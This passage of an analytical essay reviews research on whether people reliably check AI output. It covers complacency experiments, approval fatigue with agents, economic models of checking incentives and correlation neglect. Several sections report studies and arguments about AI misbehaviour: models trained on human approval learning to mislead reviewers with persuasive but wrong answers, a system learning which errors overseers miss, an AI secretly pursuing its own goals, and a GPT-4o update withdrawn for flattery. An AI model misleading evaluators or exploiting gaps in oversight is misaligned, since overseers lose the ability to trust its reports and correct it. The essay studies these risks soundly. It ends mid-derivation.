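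People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers as well as some admissions of ignorance. Sensible delegation could still explain these results. Marcoccia and colleagues rule it out because the advice was usually wrong, but participants didn't know that. When the researchers put the same questions to leading models, the models often answered correctly, except on the hardest one, so someone used to them could reasonably have expected good answers. The experiments show that people accept wrong answers about things they can't easily check, but they don't establish that people were foolish to do so.

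In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave participants short puzzles that had a tempting wrong answer but whose answers people could check. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. When asked for the price of the ball, many people say 10 cents, but it is 5. An AI assistant gave participants either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

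In the first experiment, people with access to the assistant consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its correct answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out.

The 80% figure overstates the AI's influence, because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. People without AI got 46% of the puzzles right. People with access to it got 71% right when it was set up to give the correct answer and 32% when it was set up to give the wrong one, so a faulty AI lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. Those averages include puzzles on which people never consulted the AI, so the harm to people who did was probably greater. Access to AI also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, and confidence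 did not fall significantly among people who received more faulty answers.

In another experiment with 450 people, some could earn 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they received from the AI, compared with 20% in the control group. This is some of the best evidence that people will check more when they have a reason to and can see their mistakes. But the rewards and feedback also improved people's unaided reasoning, and faulty AI still reduced their accuracy substantially, from 64% on a puzzle without AI to 46%, a gap of about 19 points. The gap in the control group was about 12 points.

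Experience with a particular AI also matters. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed five science and logic questions with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a chosen answer. For each student, the model was always right, right half the time or always wrong on the first four questions. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

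In the first experiment, students learned the correct answer after each conversation. A model that had been right four times and then argued for a false answer persuaded 96% of students, though this group had only 24 students and the researchers had picked questions the students were unsure about. This is close to what the complacency view predicts when a reliable machine suddenly fails. On the fifth question, a model that had been wrong four times still persuaded 61% of students, compared with 95% for one that had always been right.

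Students who got no feedback were not more likely to accept a reliable model's arguments. Across the experiments, they accepted the arguments of a consistently wrong model 48% of the time, and those of a consistently right one 38% of the time. Jones and colleagues also found that trust was usually high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. This complicates the complacency account somewhat, because many chatbot users trust the AI from the beginning and may not need a long run of good results to stop checking.

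### AI agents and their overseers

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, such as editing files or running code. Agents often ask their users to approve risky steps. After enough of these requests, users stop reading them closely, a problem the paper calls "approval fatigue". Agents also produce plans, explanations and actions faster than anyone can read them. Experienced programmers cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code must be correct if it passes its tests.

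The paper's main claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". As an agent takes over the work, its user practises less and knows less about what is happening. The user then finds it harder to judge the agent's actions and approves more of them without understanding them. People who learn a job with an agent from the start may never develop the skills they need to supervise it.

Mitchell and colleagues add that this could make the AI itself harder to check. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve anything that reads smoothly, training may reward confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which users will then examine even less. A system might also learn which failures users are unlikely to notice, and its errors would then collect where nobody checks.

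The argument is plausible, but some parts have more support than others. The cockpit experiments support the claims about attention. For the loss of skill, the paper cites research on people in several fields, and Shaw and Nave mention studies suggesting that doctors who defer to AI during endoscopy get worse at working without it. The paper also cites early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, but that doesn't show they had lost any ability to write or judge an essay. The feedback loop through training is a prediction, which Mitchell and colleagues call a potential loop without giving an example of a system in which it has happened.

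They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to follow and authorize as it works. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. The findings of Jones and colleagues suggest another difficulty. People adjusted their trust when they learned which answers were wrong, but someone approving hundreds of an agent's steps may never learn which approvals were mistakes.

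Another objection is that better-behaved AI will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated AI this dependable. They add that training on users' preferences won't necessarily produce it, because users tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when these make them less sceptical. Better AI could still reduce the harm from poor oversight, because an AI that makes fewer errors can leave fewer in the final work even if people miss a larger share of them.

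### Whether it is a mistake to stop watching

Most of these experiments are artificial, and a student's mistake in a flight simulator or a wrong answer about the colour of a cartoon turtle has no serious consequences. Professionals know more and have more at stake, which should make them better checkers. But the experiments also make checking easier because the machines fail so often. The automation in the 1993 study missed at least two faults every ten minutes, and Shaw and Nave's assistant was set up to be wrong half the time. A good AI at work gives people far less practice at finding errors. The effect in ordinary jobs could therefore be larger or smaller than in the laboratory.

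Experiments built around AI failures also can't show how much people should use AI. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with access to an assistant that was wrong half the time got about 51% of the puzzles right on average, compared with 46% for people without it. Relying on it helped overall, even though people accepted most of its wrong answers. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that surrender is "not inherently irrational", since following a better reasoner can be the best choice.

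Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that missing a fault while monitoring a machine doesn't prove that an operator was complacent. Even someone who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault occurs. To establish complacency, researchers need to show that the operator looked less often than they should have. Workers may also have good reasons not to check, given the time and effort it takes.

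But even a sensible level of inattention can leave people unprepared for a change. Suppose an AI gets 2% of its outputs wrong, and a user checks one output in 20 and detects 60% of the errors in those. If the error rate rises to 10%, the user will on average receive about 333 more outputs, containing about 33 errors, before catching one. A user who checked every output would catch one after about 17 outputs.

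## The view that skipping the check is often the rational choice

A worker who checks an AI's output spends their own time and effort, but much of the benefit goes to an employer, a client or a patient. Some economists therefore expect workers to skip checks even when they are alert and know exactly how often the AI is wrong. This would look like complacency, but reminding these workers that AI makes mistakes wouldn't help, because they already know.

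### Why a worker may delegate everything

Huang and colleagues model a worker who chooses what share of tasks to delegate to an AI (*d*) and how much effort to put into checking each delegated task (*s*). The chance that a task ends up done correctly is

$$p = (1-d)\,p_w + d\,p_a + d\,(1-p_a)\,\phi(s)\,p_w$$

The first term covers tasks the worker does by hand. The rest is the earlier formula for a delegated task, multiplied by the share of tasks delegated. The worker gains from successes, loses from failures, and puts effort into doing, checking and redoing the work.

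If the tasks are alike, delegating ten of them brings the worker ten times the gains and losses of delegating one. The worker therefore does best by delegating either none of them (*d* = 0) or all of them (*d* = 1). This would not hold if each extra delegated task were less attractive than the last. When Huang and colleagues added a loss that rose more steeply the more the worker delegated, some workers delegated only part of their work.

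In the paper's main example, the worker gets 75% of tasks right and the AI gets 65% right. Getting a task right instead of wrong is worth 14 points to the worker and 26 to the employer. The employer also bears 30% of the burden of the worker's effort, for instance through higher pay. Suppose doing a task by hand takes the worker 2.5 points of effort and delegating it takes none.

| | Worker does the task by hand | Worker delegates it and doesn't check |
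|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 75% | 65% |
| Worker's payoff | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Employer's payoff | 6.75 | 4.9 |

By delegating, the worker loses 1.4 points from extra failures but saves 2.5 points of effort. The employer loses 2.6 points from the same failures and saves only 0.75. The worker has made no mistake and would delegate again even knowing all the consequences.

The worker could also delegate and then check. Checking with full effort loses the worker 1 point, and the first bit of effort finds the most errors, so if that first bit isn't worthwhile, no further checking is either. With these numbers, workers don't check at all unless their full effort would expose at least 26% of the AI's errors. The employer would want checking from anyone who could expose more than about 4%. Workers who could expose between 26% and 43% do some checking, but the employer would still be better off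 if they did the tasks by hand.

Small differences in ability can cause sudden changes in behaviour. A faster worker might lose only 1 point by doing a task by hand. Delegating without checking is then no longer attractive, but delegating with checking may be. This worker does everything by hand if their full effort at checking would expose 41% of errors, but delegates everything if it would expose 42%. When they delegate, they put in only about three quarters of full effort, because more isn't worth it to them, and expose 36% of errors. The employer therefore does slightly worse with the better checker, as the success rate falls from 75% to about 74% and the employer's payoff falls from 7.20 to 7.06.

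A better AI can also make the employer worse off. Suppose the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%. A fast worker who is poor at checking used to do the tasks by hand, but now finds it worthwhile to delegate them all without checking. The success rate on these tasks falls from 75% to 70%, and the employer's payoff falls from 7.2 to 6.2.

Huang and colleagues chose these values to make the effects easy to see, so the numbers don't show how common such losses are. To illustrate how real data could fit the model, they also applied it to one clinician who diagnosed chest X-rays. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 17 of 38 cases, and the AI did so in 14 cases. With the AI's help, the clinician did so in 15 cases and took about a third less time. According to the model, the clinician exposed only about 9% of the AI's errors.

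This fits the idea that people trade accuracy for time, but the difference is only two cases. The clinician also didn't choose when to have the AI's help and, under the model, would have preferred to work without it. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of radiologists in which access to an AI didn't change performance on average, though the AI alone did better than about three quarters of them.

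### When more reliable AI leads to worse work

In Huang and colleagues' model, the worker either does a task or delegates it. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) consider a user who works alongside an AI. The AI either makes a fixed contribution or fails and contributes nothing, and the user decides how much work to do before finding out which.

In the simplest version, output is the sum of the user's skill, the user's effort and the AI's contribution, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the user has no prior skill, effort is worthwhile only if it adds at least 0.2 to expected output per unit, and the AI contributes 0.5 when it works. The user's first half unit of effort always adds to output. The second half unit adds to output only if the AI fails, so it is worthwhile only if the AI fails at least 20% of the time.

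| How often the AI works | User's effort | Expected output | User's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 81% | 0.5 | 0.905 | 0.805 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 99% | 0.5 | 0.995 | 0.895 |

When the AI works 75% of the time, the user still does all the work. As soon as reliability passes 80%, the user cuts their effort in half and expected output drops from 1 to 0.9. Output then rises slowly with reliability, but reaches 1 again only if the AI never fails. The user gains from every improvement in reliability above 80%, so they have no reason to regret the lost output.

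A more capable AI can have the same effect. If the AI still works 90% of the time but contributes a full unit when it does, the user makes no effort, and expected output falls from 0.95 to 0.9.

This doesn't happen in every kind of work. Aouad and colleagues measure how quickly extra input loses its value by −*p*″(*x*)/*p*′(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is the output from a total input of *x*. If this rate rises as input grows, making an unreliable AI more capable reduces output at first. If the rate falls, as it does when output grows logarithmically with input, a more capable AI always raises output. The example above is an extreme case of a rising rate, because extra input becomes worthless as soon as output reaches its maximum.

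The user in this model works before knowing whether the AI has failed, so their effort is also not quite checking. If the user could always tell, they would do the second half unit of work only when the AI failed. With an AI that works 90% of the time, output would return to 1, and the user's average effort would be only 0.55. Checking therefore solves this problem if it is accurate enough and takes little enough effort. Aouad and colleagues find that users who can only partly tell good output from bad may still produce less as the AI becomes more capable.

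Aouad and colleagues also predict that this could divide a workforce. Suppose the AI contributes a full unit and works 90% of the time. Skilled people who can tell when it has failed step in, while people who can't tell do nothing. Effort builds skill, so the first group stays skilled and the second falls further behind. They cite a trial in which software developers learned a new programming library. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a later test of their understanding and were not significantly more productive. The trial supports the claim that people learn less when AI does the work, but it doesn't test whether a workforce splits in two.

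### What it costs to pay people to check

Employers usually can't see how carefully someone has read a document, so they have to pay for results rather than for checking. If the AI is almost always right, a careless worker's results look nearly as good as a careful one's. As AI becomes more accurate, employers must therefore pay more to keep people checking it, which Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call the human-AI contracting paradox.

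Suppose a check takes $1 worth of a worker's effort and catches half of the AI's errors, which the worker then fixes. The employer loses $1,000 for each error that gets through and pays the worker a bonus for each correct output.

| AI's error rate | Value of one check to the employer | Bonus needed per correct output |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50 | $20 |
| 1% | $5 | $200 |
| 0.1% | $0.50 | $2,000 |

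At an error rate of 10%, a check raises the worker's chance of earning the bonus by five percentage points, so a bonus of $20 covers the $1 of effort. At 1%, the check raises that chance by only half a point. The check is still worth five times the effort, but to get the worker to do it, the employer would have to pay a $200 bonus for almost every output, including all those the AI got right by itself. At 0.1%, the check is no longer worth the effort, so the employer should want the worker to skip it.

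Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version of this result. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs, expected pay has to grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate. Under any scheme that bases pay only on which outputs are correct, including those in which the employer checks a random sample, pay still has to grow without limit as *p* approaches zero, though possibly more slowly.

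The proofs assume that pay can't be negative. In the example, a $200 fine for each error would give workers the same reason to check as a $200 bonus for each correct output, and would cost the employer far less. Liability rules work partly this way. But few employees would accept a job where one missed error could cost them weeks of pay.

According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, a rational employer might instead delay using the AI, rely on it completely and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI because people would pay more attention to it. Athey, Bryan and Gans had already found in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that an employer who wants to keep people working hard may invest less in making an AI reliable.

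Yin and colleagues propose planting errors on purpose and paying workers a bonus for each one they correct. In the example, if the employer planted errors in 5% of outputs, a $40 bonus would be enough. Workers who checked would catch half of the planted errors, so the cost would average $1 per output however good the AI became. The scheme works only if workers can't tell planted errors from real ones. It also requires making the system fail deliberately, which Bainbridge thought would lose operators' trust.

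AI can raise what employers must pay for careful work, even if the AI's accuracy doesn't change. In *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) assume that AI reduces the effort needed for acceptable work by more than it reduces the effort needed for careful work. Suppose a worker needs $100 to make up for the effort of a careful report and $60 for an acceptable one. Careful reports always turn out well, and acceptable ones do 80% of the time. An employer who pays only for reports that turn out well must offer $200 to make care worthwhile for the worker. If AI lowers the two amounts to $80 and $20, the employer must offer $300, even though careful work has become easier. Fahn and colleagues predict that some employers will instead offer worse-paid jobs that require only acceptable work.

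Many employers don't pay for checking. Fahn and Li point out that firms tend to judge people by the documents, slides and analyses they produce, while checking is slow and mostly invisible. They call weak checking a rational response to these incentives. Their example is Deloitte Australia, which agreed in October 2025 to refund part of its fee for a 237-page government report that contained apparent AI errors, including citations to papers that don't exist. However, the refund alone doesn't establish why nobody caught the errors.

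### Evidence that effort affects checking

If people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, they should check less when finding an error creates more work for them. In Huang and colleagues' model, a worker who finds an error has to redo the task, so the worker has less reason to look for errors in tasks that take more effort to redo.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people doing a data-labelling task reviewed labels that an AI had suggested. They corrected the AI's suggestions less often when a correction took extra work.

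Some offices require staff to fix or document every error they report. The rule is meant to make checking more thorough, but it also means that reviewers create more work for themselves when they report an error. Some may then stop looking, while others may notice an error and keep quiet. A manager couldn't tell these cases apart, because the error goes unreported in both. A low detection rate may therefore partly reflect reviewers' unwillingness to do the extra work.

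The experiment supports the claim that effort matters, but it doesn't show that people chose the best amount of checking. Someone who always avoids extra work would behave the same way, whether or not the correction was worth making.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found a more selective response in an online fact-checking experiment, where participants put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. This is sensible if confident predictions are more often right, because a check is then less likely to find an error.

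### Checking as the scarce resource

So far, the employer has wanted more checking than the worker has. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that firms will often choose to skip checking too. As computing power and recorded knowledge grow, AI agents that can do long tasks with little instruction become cheaper to use. The cost of verifying their work falls much more slowly, because it depends on people's time and experience. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens, they argue, and people's capacity to check, or "human verification bandwidth", becomes the main limit on economic growth.

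Catalini and colleagues think this explains which uses of AI people adopted first. People can judge a chat reply, a picture or a few lines of code in seconds, but an expert may need a long time to check work that took an agent days. If a task costs little to automate but too much to verify, a competitive firm may use the output unchecked. The firm's interests then conflict with everyone else's, as the worker's did with the employer's, because the firm keeps the savings while other people bear part of the harm from errors that come to light later.

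Like Bainbridge, they expect the next generation to have fewer skilled checkers. AI is taking over the junior jobs in which people learn to judge work, and senior experts are helping to train the systems that may replace them. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Murray reports research, cited in the paper, showing that employment fell by about 16% among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI. This fits the prediction, but it will take years to find out whether having fewer junior workers leads to fewer competent checkers.

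Much of the argument depends on the claim that checking will stay expensive. Fahn and Li note that mathematics is one clear exception, because software such as Lean can verify a proof without a person reading every step. They add that strategy, policy analysis and much software design can't be verified this way, because the work depends on judgement and context. Firms can also use one AI to check another, but Catalini and colleagues warn that both may miss the same errors and give false confidence. How scarce checking becomes will therefore vary a lot between fields. A firm whose software can test most of its output needs human checkers much less than one that sells legal or medical advice.

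### If users don't know how often the AI is wrong

One objection to these models is that they assume knowledge people rarely have. Yin and colleagues assume that the worker knows the AI's error rate and how likely a given amount of effort is to correct an error. Aouad and colleagues assume that the user knows how often the AI fails. Few people who use a chatbot at work could give either figure.

People's beliefs about AI may also be wrong in predictable ways. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) proposes that people judge an AI by the features of a task that matter to humans. If so, they may expect few errors on tasks that people find easy, even if the AI often gets them wrong. In the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own judgement. So people can put too much effort into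 some checks and too little into others.

Huang and colleagues tested how their results change when the worker's belief is wrong. If workers overestimate the AI, more of them delegate without enough checking. If they underestimate it, more of them work by hand, which avoids some harm but gives up some of the AI's benefits. If the fast worker who is poor at checking thinks the AI is right 70% of the time when the true figure is 65%, the worker delegates everything. The employer's payoff falls from 7.2 to 4.9, and the worker's falls from 3.5 to 3.1. Skipping the check is no longer good for the worker, although it seems reasonable given what they believe.

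Human checking can therefore fail whether or not skipping the check is rational. Workers who know the AI's error rate may still skip checks that their employers want, and they need a better reason to check or an easier way to do it. Workers who don't know the error rate may skip checks that they would want to make if they knew it, so telling them can help. Both problems seem to be real, since rewards with feedback made people reject more wrong answers in the puzzle experiment, while money alone changed little in the film experiments.

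Knowledge of the error rate matters most when the AI gets worse. In Aouad and colleagues' example, suppose the AI used to work 90% of the time and now works 75% of the time. A user who knows this goes from half effort back to full effort, and output rises from 0.95 to 1. Human effort more than makes up for the AI's decline, as the hopeful view predicts. But if the user hears about only 60% of the failures, they will think the AI fails 15% of the time instead of 25%. That is below the 20% at which extra work becomes worthwhile, so they continue at half effort and output falls to 0.875.

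## The view that careful checkers miss errors they have no independent way to see

A worker with good reasons to check an AI's output can check it carefully and still miss an error because nothing they can see reveals it. On this view, the main limit on checking is what people can detect rather than how hard they try, so reminders and bonuses help only with errors that people can notice.

### Why a careful check can fail

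Some checkers are experts in their subject but not in how AI fails. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026), specialists judged an AI system's answers to scholarly questions. One spotted a contradiction because they knew that two states in the answer could not both hold. But the specialists overlooked false citations. The study suggests that they didn't know how often language models invent references and had little time to check the citations.

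Some checkers see only the evidence the AI used. If an AI adds up a company's sales from a spreadsheet with a wrong figure, an accountant who redoes the sum from that spreadsheet will get the same wrong total, however careful they are.

Fluent writing also hides the usual signs of error. Readers often distrust a text that contradicts itself, skips details or lacks references, but a language model can avoid these faults and still be wrong. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated AI answers tended to reward dense text and long lists of references, even when the references were irrelevant or not credible. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports a similar problem when language models check other models' solutions. Wrong solutions from weak models often contradicted themselves and were easy to reject, while strong models built consistent arguments on an early mistake. So although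 a better AI makes fewer errors, the remaining ones may be harder to detect.

### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Suppose an AI gets 10 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong, and a checker working alone would also get 10 wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, the checker misses 10% of the AI's errors, so one of the ten goes uncaught. If the AI and the checker rely on the same evidence, the checker might miss 60%, and six go uncaught.

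| | Unrelated mistakes | Shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81 | 86 |
| Only the AI wrong | 9 | 4 |
| Only the checker wrong | 9 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 6 |

The checker is right 90 times in both columns, so testing the checker alone would not reveal the difference. With shared evidence, six times as many errors get through, but the checker disagrees with the AI only eight times instead of 18, which a manager might take as a good sign.

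Adding checkers helps little when they all rely on the same misleading evidence as the AI. Suppose the AI makes 10 errors and five come from such evidence, so every checker misses them. If each checker also misses one in five of the other errors, a single checker would miss six in total. A second checker would reduce this only to 5.2 on average, and no number of extra checkers could bring it below five. If everyone's mistakes were unrelated and the second checker missed one error in 10, adding that checker would cut the errors that get through from one in 100 to one in 1,000.

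If the AI gets worse, human effort can offset the change only when people can see the new errors. If the AI's errors double to 20 and all the new ones are of the visible kind, eight get through, and extra effort could bring that down towards five. If all the new ones come from the misleading evidence, 16 get through, and even the most diligent checker would still miss 15.

### Mistaking repeated evidence for a second opinion

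Shared evidence can also mislead people when the AI has made no mistake. Suppose half the patients with certain symptoms have a disease. One patient's scan shows a shadow that is four times as common in people with the disease, but their blood test gives a result that is eight times as common in people without it. The odds of disease are 4 to 8, a one-in-three chance. An AI given only the scan reports odds of 4 to 1, which is correct on its evidence. A doctor who has already taken the shadow into account, but treats the AI's report as new evidence, counts the shadow twice and gets odds of 16 to 8, a two-in-three chance.

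Zewe (2026), in *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, reported MIT research on this mistake, which economists call *correlation neglect*. The research itself is by Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. In their model, a person and an AI each see some of the available clues, and the overlap *λ* is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Each side's evidence adds up to a log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of the odds it gives for one answer over the other. A person who ignores the overlap chooses an answer by the sign of

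$$\ell_H + \hat{\beta}\,\ell_A$$

where *ℓ<sub>H</sub>* is the person's evidence, *ℓ<sub>A</sub>* is the AI's, and *β̂* is how much the person trusts the AI, with 1 meaning full weight. A person who allowed for the overlap would adjust the weights to avoid counting the same clue twice.

Kong and colleagues measure the strength of each side's evidence by its capability, *τ*. Someone with capability *τ* who works alone is right with probability Φ(√(*τ*/2)), where Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a probability. They prove that the AI makes a person who ignores the overlap less accurate than they would be alone when

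$$\tau_A < \frac{\hat{\beta} + 2\lambda - 2}{\hat{\beta}}\,\tau_H$$

If the person fully trusts the AI, this can happen only if they already have more than half of the AI's clues. The table shows the formulas' results for a person who is right 76.0% of the time when working alone, fully trusts the AI and has 90% of its clues.

| AI's accuracy alone | Person's accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|
| 58.8% | 75.4% |
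| 64.7% | 75.1% |
| 73.6% | 76.0% |
| 77.1% | 76.9% |

From the first row to the second, the AI improves but the joint decisions get slightly worse, because a stronger AI gives the person more evidence to count twice. The effect is small. For someone who trusts the AI fully, the loss compared with working alone is never more than about 1.5 percentage points under these formulas, though giving the AI too much weight can cause a larger loss. This harm occurs only when the AI is less accurate than the person. When the AI is more accurate, as in the last row, ignoring the overlap can instead make the pair less accurate than the AI alone.

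Kong and colleagues then applied the model to an existing experiment in which online workers answered exam questions, saw an AI's response and answered again. With the AI's help, accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. The estimated overlap between the workers' evidence and the AI's was small, at 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama-3.1-8b, a smaller model. The workers also gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. At that level of trust, the AI could harm a worker who ignored the overlap only if the overlap exceeded about 86%.

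The experiment therefore doesn't show that repeated evidence made anyone worse. The clearest failure was that workers relied too little on GPT-4o. It was right 88% of the time alone, but workers who used it were right only 85% of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose between the worker's answer and the AI's based on the worker's confidence and the AI's record on each question. The rule would have raised accuracy by 2.6 points with GPT-4o but lowered it by 1.4 points with Llama. They attribute the drop to the workers' ability to read and judge Llama's reasoning, which gave them independent information that the rule lacked.

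Radiology provides better evidence of harm. In a study that Wharton describes, radiologists gave the AI too little weight overall, but they also double-counted evidence that both they and the AI had used. Averaging the results hid two opposite effects. One of the researchers told MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, that radiologists were more accurate with the AI's help when it was confident, but less accurate than they were without it when it was uncertain.

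### Why the limit may tighten as AI improves

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend, expect errors to become harder to detect as AI becomes more capable than its evaluators. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which AI agents do the research that establishes whether the next, more capable system is safe. Some of this work is "crisp", such as proving a theorem, and experts can agree on whether the result is right. Other work is "fuzzy", such as deciding what an experiment implies about a system's real-world behaviour, and human judgement on some of these questions is consistently flawed.

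Like Mitchell and colleagues, Bowkis and colleagues expect training on human approval to leave mainly the errors that reviewers miss. An AI may also make mistakes that no person would, in places where reviewers don't think to look. In time, its arguments may use concepts that people can't understand.

Reviewers could also misjudge a large body of research even if every paper in it is sound. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new AI is secretly pursuing its own goals, and ten papers each find evidence that is twice as likely if the AI is not doing so. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and so provide no evidence, it falls only to about 5%. Bowkis and colleagues think AI-generated research is especially prone to this problem because the AI agents producing it share training data and internal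 parameters.

Proponents of this view acknowledge that later experiments have often exposed bad ideas that reviewers accepted, but argue that developers who release a dangerous AI because of a mistaken safety assessment may not get a second chance. They also concede that many current AI errors are relatively easy to catch, but they predict that checkers will miss errors in harder work.

### An experiment on training for approval

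*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training for approval makes errors harder to detect. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. A program that imitates human ratings usually gives the rewards.

In one task, a model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other, the model wrote computer programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Wen and colleagues compared the share of wrong outputs that people accepted before and after the model's training, using questions that the model got wrong both times.

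| Task and source of the reward | Accepted before training | Accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages: imitation of human judgements on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages: imitation of general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs: passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training barely changed how often the model was right, and people did not put in less effort after it. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after the training, while the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after it and ran slightly more tests of their own. After training, the model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote.

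This seems to be strong evidence that people can catch fewer errors even when they check just as carefully. However, three minutes is not enough to read several thousand words, so more time might have helped the readers.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the training code and found that it cut the passages so short that, for more than 85% of the questions, the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward program was never given the passages, so it could reward arguments for being persuasive but not for being true. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the second version of the experiment with a newer model and the full passages, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. In a reply printed with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via rlhf*, another version of the critique, Wen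 and colleagues defended the design as realistic because people with little time can't check long documents either.

The critique makes the experiment poor evidence that ordinary training produces misleading models. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the experiment, so the critique doesn't undermine the finding that people missed more errors when the wrong answers were more persuasive. The critics also accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in products that learned from users' feedback. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) mentions one failure of this general kind, an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

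### When checking is easier than producing

People who are more hopeful about checking reply that it is often far easier than producing the work. Solving a Sudoku means searching through many possibilities, but anyone can check a finished grid by looking at its rows, columns and boxes. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes this gap to the time search takes, since someone who can test answers could also find one by trying candidates until one passed, but this might take far too long. The checker also relies on the puzzle's rules, not the AI's reasoning, so they don't need to know how the AI reached its answer.

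Outside sources can do the same for facts. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) found that in most web-research tasks, checking an answer took less searching than finding it, and that the gap grew as tasks got harder. Wilner, the retired judge, caught the State Farm errors by looking up cases in records that the AI had not written. In the earlier example, a second checker reduced the errors that got through from 6 to 5.2, whereas a source that exposed four of the five hidden errors would reduce them to 2.

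Mathematicians and programmers have even better tools. Cunningham (2025) notes in *LLM verification* that programmers check AI-written code with automatic tests. Mathematicians can use Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so a persuasive style makes no difference.

But for many tasks, checking an answer is no easier than producing one. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei points out that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it. Inventing a diet takes a moment, but finding out whether it improves people's health takes years. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) adds that producing an answer can be easier than checking one when a question has many acceptable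 answers, because the answerer needs to find only one of them, while the checker must be able to tell whether any given answer is acceptable.

Checking may be too hard to do reliably even when it is easier than producing the work. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike says that people would struggle to find all the subtle bugs in a large AI-written program, but could more easily confirm a bug that another AI pointed out. The second AI helps most if it fails in different ways from the first. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that a model from a different family checked answers to multiple-choice knowledge questions as well as a much stronger model did, but the stronger model did better on open-ended trivia.

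Tests can also lose their independence. Wen and colleagues rewarded their model for passing simple tests. The students then checked its programs with simple tests of their own, and some wrong programs passed. *The Verification Horizon* argues that any automatic check only approximates what people want. Even Lean establishes only that a proof is valid for the statement it was given, so someone still has to check that the statement means what they intended.

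## How passive reliance and weak checking reduce protection: one calculation

The four views give different reasons why human checking might or might not make up for a worse AI. A small model with invented numbers can compare them. It uses Huang and colleagues' formula for the chance that a delegated task ends up right, and assumes that the user always gives the task to the AI:

$$p = p_a + (1-p_a)\,\phi(s)\,p_w$$

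As before, *p<sub>a</sub>* is the AI's accuracy, *φ(s)* is the detection rate at checking effort *s*, and *p<sub>w</sub>* is the user's accuracy when working alone, which is also their repair rate.

### The value of effort and the response of effort

A little more checking raises the chance of success at the rate

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial s} = (1-p_a)\,\phi'(s)\,p_w$$

where *φ′(s)* is the rate at which extra effort exposes more of the AI's errors. Differentiating again, this time with respect to the AI's accuracy, gives

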